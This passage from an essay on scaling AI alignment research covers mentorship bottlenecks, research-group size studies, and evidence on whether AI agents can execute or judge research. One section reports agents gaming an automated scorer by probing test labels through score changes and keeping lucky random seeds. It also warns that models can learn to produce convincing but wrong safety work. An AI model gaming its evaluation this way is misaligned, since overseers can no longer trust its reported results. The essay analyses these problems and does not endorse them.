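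Kidd now relies on what he calls a chain of trust, in which expert advisers help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. For one summer programme, about 30 advisers reviewed 275 prospective mentors. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and used other information to choose among the rest. But if the advisers learned their views from one another, they will share some mistakes, and the mentors they favour may pass them on to the fellows.

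Kidd also told Haimes that MATS tries to limit this risk by listing research agendas that deserve extra support and reserving some places for them, so that perhaps 20 long shots together make up a sizeable part of its portfolio. In an earlier retrospective, MATS said it planned to move away from a heavy concentration on interpretability. Someone still has to decide on the mix. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, is for one person to propose how to divide fellows among mentors and agendas three or four times a year.

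Good researchers also change their minds. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, and since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability and more optimistic about pragmatic approaches. His earlier scholars still published useful work, and he may have learned from their results. But if one mentor had set the direction for a whole field until mid-2024, many people would have had to change course at once.

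A laboratory can reduce the risk by dividing its newcomers among senior researchers who disagree, without first making those researchers agree on a plan. Some newcomers will then work on directions that most of the senior staff consider inferior. This is probably worth accepting for strategic choices, where senior researchers have the least evidence that they are right. For tactical matters such as standard controls, the laboratory should adopt whatever works.

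### Evidence from research groups in other sciences

About half of the more than 3,700 doctoral students in the survey behind the Nature editorial said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. Of those students who got less than an hour, 69% were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82% of those who got more time. Satisfaction is only loosely related to research quality, but the survey shows that university supervisors commonly spend no more time on each person than Nanda and Turner do.

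Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, compared group size with output for 398 heads of biology groups in Britain. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, and the largest had 31. Doubling a group's size was associated with about 48% more papers. This looks like evidence that large groups become inefficient, but Cook and colleagues found a better explanation. A straight line fitted the data about as well as any curve:

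papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

Each extra member added about two papers over five years, whether the group was small or large. Papers per person were lower in larger groups only because the leader's contribution, about equal to that of five other members, was averaged over more people.

Cook and colleagues conclude that funders should generally pay for more leaders with small groups. By their formula, two leaders with five people each would publish about 39 papers, while one leader with ten people would publish 29. But a laboratory in an emergency can't simply hire more leaders. If the number of leaders is fixed, adding newcomers to existing groups would still increase output, because by the same formula a leader with ten people publishes more than a leader with five.

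Applying this directly to alignment would be rash. Good leaders attract more staff, which could hide some of the harm from large groups. Most of these biologists also had doctorates or were working towards them, and papers are a poor measure of whether anyone chose the right experiment. Cook and colleagues found that papers from larger groups appeared in slightly more prominent journals and got slightly more citations, so large groups weren't obviously publishing worse work. But group size explained only about 2% of the variation in journal prominence.

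Other research is divided on how group size affects performance. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used a mathematical model in which contact between members drives a group's quality, and concluded that supporting medium-sized groups over large ones improves a discipline's overall performance. *Academic research groups* (2015) reports that adding staff to already large teams increases the volume of research but not its quality, except in unusually well-managed groups whose members stayed in contact despite their numbers. However, Cook and colleagues consider the statistical support for an optimal group size limited. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) found largely constant returns to size in 106 of 183 fields in Italian universities, and increasing returns in only 18.

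Studies disagree about how the size of a research team affects its productivity. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, covers twelve studies that reached a single overall finding about teams, as opposed to whole departments or universities. Three found that productivity rose with size, three that it fell and three that size made no difference. Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear. These results don't support any particular supervision ratio.

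Large groups may harm the people in them more than they harm the group's output. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studied mentors and their students and postdocs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It counted researchers as having survived in academia if they supervised at least one person of their own within 25 years. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30–40% lower for people from the largest quarter of groups than for those from the smallest quarter. Among survivors, those from large groups generally had more citations and more students.

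Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains much of this. In large groups, people who stayed in academia had written more papers with their mentor than people who dropped out, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. People with more productive mentors were also less likely to stay, perhaps because those mentors were busier. But a mentor may write more papers with students who already look promising, and some of those counted as dropouts probably left for good jobs in industry. The data also omit informal help from postdocs and other colleagues.

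These findings matter more when a senior researcher is teaching newcomers judgment than when she is supplying her own. A laboratory that needs results in six months might accept the model's recommended allocation, in which she spends most of her time on a few promising teams. If it also wants many of its newcomers to become independent, it will need other people to give the remaining teams attention.

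### Adding a second tier of research managers

Large organisations usually get round a shortage of senior time by putting managers between senior researchers and newcomers. After the 2024 interviews, a member of the MATS team guessed that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Managers can have managers too, and a senior research manager at MATS starts by leading three or four research managers, according to the job description *Senior Research Manager*.

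Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman describe how the Existential Risk Alliance supervised fellows in its 2023 research fellowship in Cambridge. Each fellow had a mentor who knew the subject and a research manager who kept the project on track. Each week, the manager spent an hour meeting each fellow, half an hour preparing, and up to three more hours on feedback, exploring ideas and casual conversation. A manager who spent three hours a week on each fellow could look after about 13 in a 40-hour week, with no time for anything else.

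Fellows valued having a manager available to question their plans, help them set realistic goals and introduce them to other researchers. But most fellows answered a survey, and most of those who did found discussing the substance of their research considerably more valuable with their mentors than with their managers. Some also considered the managers too junior. Räuker and Futerman warn that the more critical fellows may not have replied. The managers seem to have saved mentors time on planning and morale but couldn't fully replace the mentors' judgment.

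In the invented model, managers could help by reading results and passing on only what the senior researcher needs. If this cut her reading from an hour to 15 minutes a week per project, she could fully direct almost nine projects and expect 2.9 successes instead of 2.2. But managers' summaries, like newcomers', might leave out the unusual results she needs to see.

Managers could also make some of the decisions. Suppose they make four of the five decisions on each project and are right 70% of the time, while the senior researcher makes the fifth. She could then cover about 31 projects and expect 5.9 successes. But this would take 80 hours a week of managers' time, or 20 hours from each of four people. If those four and the senior researcher each fully directed their own projects and did their own reading, they could expect 6.7 successes together. Most of the gain comes from having four more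 people who judge better than newcomers, not from placing them under her.

Finding those four people is the hard part. Kidd told Haimes that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety. For that reason, MATS chooses the applicants who could soonest lead research and supervise others, rather than those it could improve most. Many of its fellows have started mentoring in other programmes during their own fellowship or soon afterwards. This suggests some people can begin to supervise within a year, although Kidd gives no evidence of how well they do it.

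A six-month surge leaves little time to find such people among the newcomers, especially if three months isn't long enough to see who can work independently. A laboratory that expects to need them should therefore choose and train them beforehand, perhaps by having each researcher with a year or two of experience direct one newcomer's project. It could then compare these researchers' decisions with a senior researcher's to see who needs the least guidance.

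## Whether AI systems can supply the execution or the judgment

A laboratory that can't find enough people to supervise newcomers may wonder whether it needs the newcomers. AI agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results) can already do much of what surge staff would do. The laboratory might also hope a model could answer some of the questions that now wait for a senior researcher. The evidence that agents can execute is much better than the evidence that they can judge, though a good deal of it comes from companies that sell the models.

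### A problem with a score

The strongest evidence on execution is the experiment in which Anthropic's nine agents seemed to make up for a lack of taste with volume. The underlying paper is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their task imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model labels examples, with many mistakes, and a model eight times as large learns from those labels. On the main dataset, each example was a pair of chatbot answers, and the models had to pick the better one. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

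gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. The two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, which would put the strong model at 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would put it at 79.4%.

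The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. The two researchers, who co-wrote the paper, had seven days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, had the code for the methods that the researchers had tuned, and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. But they cost only about $22 an hour, so a laboratory may not mind that they needed more time. The $15,000 a month that an Anthropic fellow can spend on computing would pay for about 680 hours of agent work.

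Unlimited scoring also gave the agents new ways to cheat. They could work out the correct label for a test example by changing their answer to it and seeing whether the score rose. They also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

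Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role people played. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that piece, makes the same point in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and asks when machines will be able to propose good research directions themselves. Both accounts understate the human contribution, because people also built datasets that were hard to game, kept the correct labels away from the agents, caught the cheating and tried the best ideas on new data, and most of that work takes tactical taste.

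On the other hand, Wen and colleagues were not especially good at predicting which ideas would work, and the agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail. Detailed guidance also seemed to do harm. In early runs, agents did worse with a fixed workflow, or with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, than with a vague direction and the freedom to pursue it. With that freedom, they tended to run a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run. These observations come from development work that the team didn't repeat at full scale.

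The agents' best method carried over from chatbot answers to maths and programming problems, while another worked for maths but not programming. On the production model Claude Sonnet 4, one of the top methods gained only half a percentage point, though Wen and colleagues suspect they drew too weak a signal from the model. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

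Chen, Wen and Kirchner later gave agents a broader job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents had to propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the best one for deception also beat ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. As in the earlier experiment, people had already decided what to measure.

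### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it saw before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original papers' authors then graded.

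The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People did some setup, fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

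But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

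An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious, but it listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

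These are failures of research taste as Nanda defines it, because the agents misjudged which results to trust and when to start again. The evidence covers only two questions. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

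Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which gave up their more marketable claims and reported negative results, but did so too readily. Agents that have a score to raise will work on a problem for hundreds of hours and may cheat, but without a score they seem to stop too early because they can't tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea.

### What newcomers add when agents execute

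Surge staff who can only carry out specified experiments would add much less to a laboratory with good agents. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These are the company's own figures for a task with a fixed score, and it warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real-world gain.

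Faster execution makes the remaining decisions arrive sooner. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose the probe project takes 60 working days, 48 for execution and 12 for deciding what to do. If agents execute ten times as fast, the project takes about 17 days, making it 3.6 times as fast. Even instant execution would make it only five times as fast. With twenty such projects running at once, the 160 decisions that need taste would arrive at more than nine a day instead of fewer than three. A senior researcher who was already struggling to keep up would fall behind much sooner.

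Newcomers could still help by checking what the agents produce. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now generate far more ideas than they can pursue. In the weak-to-strong experiment, somebody had to notice that a method with an excellent score was not using the teacher. In the persona project, a person who had judged which criticisms in the AI reviews mattered most could have told the agent to collect better data on the second day.

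When an agent writes the code, an experimental scientist who programs slowly but habitually looks for rival explanations has more to offer, while a software engineer who knows little about models has less, because the agent can do what the engineer was good at. But neither will be reliable at checking the agent's work straight away. When METR asked outside contractors to grade solutions in unfamiliar code, they agreed with one another much less than the maintainers did.

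AI agents probably reduce the months newcomers need to learn execution skills, and some newcomers may not need to learn them at all. But agents don't speed up learning to interpret results, and they make that skill necessary from the first week.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models can make the decisions as well. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude and found 129 moments when someone took a detour, meaning that they pursued a direction that led away from the answer before they got back on track. It showed various models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview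 won 64% of the time in April 2026.

As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison isn't fair, because it chose moments when the researcher had done badly. Many club chess players could likewise improve on the moves that lost a stronger player the game. The judge also had information about what happened after the researcher's step, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a detour too. As a Claude model, the judge might also favour reasoning that resembles its own.

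In a footnote, Anthropic gives the results of a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two tests together allow a rough estimate of how a model would do across a whole project. If the researcher makes a poor move at a share *q* of all moments, then

model's share of wins = 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

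If one in five of the researcher's moves is poor, the model's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time. It would be better more often than not only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were poor. Both estimates assume that the 20% figure Anthropic gives for its models in general also applies to Mythos Preview.

A researcher might still benefit from asking the model only when something seems to be going wrong, but would first have to notice the problem. The researchers in this test evidently didn't notice right away.

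The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, a 13-point gain is unlikely to be entirely luck. It suggests that models are getting better at tactical decisions, or at least at decisions that a Claude judge approves of. A lab planning a surge would also want a comparison between models and newcomers, who presumably take more detours than Anthropic's researchers.

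### Judging research proposals

The *TASTE* benchmark tests whether models can predict which of two alignment proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Agreement among the ten researchers was 77% after heavy filtering. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns cover the version of the test where the model could see the question, and separate pairs of proposals that answered different questions from pairs that answered the same one.

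| Model | Released | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% | 47% | 22% |

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs and found almost exactly the range of scores that guessing would typically produce, from about 40% for the worst model to about 60% for the best. The overall scores therefore don't show that any model can do the task. Claude Opus 5, the newest model in the test, did no better than much older ones.

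Some details suggest that the models aren't guessing, though. Someone guessing would get 69% of 74 pairs right less than once in a thousand attempts. That overstates the case for Fable 5, because 69% is the highest of many scores and the same few proposals appear repeatedly. But Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, or about 11 more pairs. It improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both versions.

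The models did worse than guessing on proposals that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues trace this to a bias towards following instructions. The raters were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals answered it well enough. The models received the same instruction but still judged proposals on this, and it was the basis for 42% of their written justifications on these pairs. Hiding the question improved the results of five leading models by 17 percentage points on average, or about three pairs out of 18.

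Swapping the order of the proposals changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, but Fable 5's by only 4. The wording of the request could also matter. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own judgment, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed. A laboratory relying on a model's judgment would want to ask several times, varying the order and wording.

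Showing the models examples of the researchers' past ratings raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Many of the models' written justifications relied on crude rules about a rater. In one, the model described a rater as a cautious scorer who marked down projects that used a lot of artificial data, and it chose accordingly.

A low score on *TASTE* doesn't necessarily mean a model has bad judgment. The models' preferences correlated with their own views of which proposal was more important (0.56 to 0.83 for five leading models) and had little to do with novelty. The raters' preferences seem to have followed novelty more than importance. If importance is the better guide to which alignment projects are worth doing, the models could be right where they disagree with the raters. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whose judgment is better.

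### Whether models choose what researchers choose

*IdeaTaste* compares models with a whole research community instead of with individual raters. AI agents read the papers a field had published by the end of 2025 and wrote proposals for new work. The benchmark compares more than 90,000 of these proposals with what researchers in the same field published in 2026. It covers four areas of computer science, none of which is alignment. A language model summarises each paper and proposal by type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The benchmark then checks which of these match between proposals and papers, and gives rarer kinds of match more weight.

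Researchers don't match one another closely either. In machine learning systems, papers from 2026 scored 13.6% when compared with one another. The agents reached only about 18% of the human level on ideas, averaged over all four areas, and about 26% on citations. They often chose the same problems as researchers, for similar reasons, but seldom proposed the same approach or plan. Neither more information about the field nor populations of agents up to 17 times as large closed the gap.

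Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from an AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, so they didn't see the agents' unusual proposals as good ideas that researchers had overlooked. They rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. But expected success is a forecast, and the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues forecast badly.

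The 18% may be only a rough measure of taste. Researchers publishing in 2026 could react to new models and papers from that year, which the agents couldn't see. Also, Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, scored 4.3% in machine learning systems without extra help, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 1.4%. The older model probably doesn't have better taste, but its proposals may be more generic and so match more papers.

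Even so, the results resemble those of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents began with sensible hypotheses and then went wrong when they had to turn them into convincing experiments. In people, strategic taste usually develops last. Models may seem to reverse this pattern because they can learn from thousands of paper introductions which problems a field considers worthwhile. That gives them the field's consensus on strategy, which may be wrong.

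### Copying one researcher's taste

A laboratory might prefer a model that imitates a senior researcher it trusts. Fan, Wang and colleagues built such a system in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and tested it mainly with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher supplied just 15 choices, each between two research proposals.

The system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance, and these scores are the same for everyone. It then learns how much weight each researcher gives to each criterion. Leaving out some extra rules for special cases, it predicts that a researcher prefers proposal A to proposal B if

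*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ > 0

where each *x* is A's score on a criterion minus B's, and each *w* is the researcher's weight for that criterion. Suppose A scores two points higher on novelty and two points lower on generality, and the proposals are otherwise equal. A researcher with weights of 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for generality gets a total of 0.8 and prefers A. One with the opposite weights gets −0.8 and prefers B. Fan and colleagues did find researchers who made opposite choices between the same proposals.

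Fifteen choices are too few to learn someone's taste from scratch, so the system starts with weights that fit the wider community and adjusts them. During training, it also uses evidence that emerged after a proposal, such as results and citations, to improve how it scores proposals. The shared scores and the starting weights therefore depend partly on what happened later, and only the adjustment to the weights comes from the researcher's own choices.

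A model like this could answer newcomers at once, which would help with the queue for a senior researcher's time. But copying loses accuracy. In the earlier model of her week, the senior researcher made the right decision 80% of the time and newcomers 60%. Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, and an imitation of her picks what she would pick on a share *A* of them. If its departures from her choices are unrelated to whether she is right, then

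imitation's accuracy = 0.8*A* + 0.2(1 − *A*)

An imitation that matched her 77% of the time would be right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than a newcomer. One that matched her 60% of the time, as often as Fable 5 matched the raters in *TASTE*, would be right 56% of the time, so newcomers would do better to ignore it. An imitation would need to match her about 83% of the time to be right on 70% of decisions.

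An accurate copy of a senior researcher also repeats her mistakes in every project that consults it. A laboratory could instead copy several senior researchers who disagree with each other, and then focus on the questions the copies answer differently. Those questions are probably the best use of the researchers' own time.

### Whether judgment will stay scarce

Anthropic offers two readings of its evidence. In the more cautious one, models never acquire good research taste, so people set directions while models do nearly everything else. Each person then directs far more work than before, and human judgment becomes the scarce contribution. In the other, models eventually acquire taste, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. Anthropic also considers it possible, but unlikely, that progress will stall because scaling may never produce the judgment of a great researcher. Because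 Anthropic sells the models and chose most of the measures, others should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the results.

The feedback argument suggests that both readings may be right, for different decisions. People are slow to learn research taste because they see so few outcomes, but a model can learn from thousands. GPT-4.1, for example, became much better at predicting which published methods worked after training on 6,000 earlier outcomes. The same approach could plausibly work for many tactical decisions in alignment, where experiments produce results within days and agents can run thousands of them. If it does, senior researchers' advantage in designing experiments could shrink within a few years.

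A model can't learn strategic judgment from verdicts on which research programmes made powerful AI safer, because no such verdicts exist. It can learn what senior researchers think, and perhaps argue for it better than they do, but that wouldn't make it any clearer whether they are right.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that research tasks without a ground truth are hard to automate safely. A developer can't train a model on correct answers to such tasks or check its work against them. The developer could instead reward work that experts approve of, but that would also reward mistakes the experts miss. The model may become very good at writing convincing papers about whether a system is safe without being good at determining whether it is.

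This problem gets worse when one model designs and interprets two hundred studies, because it may make the same mistake in all of them, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. If a team of newcomers mistakes a detector of persona prompts for a detector of lies, another team may get a different result and expose the mistake. Newcomers who design some studies without consulting the model could be valuable even if their judgment is worse on average, because they will make different mistakes.
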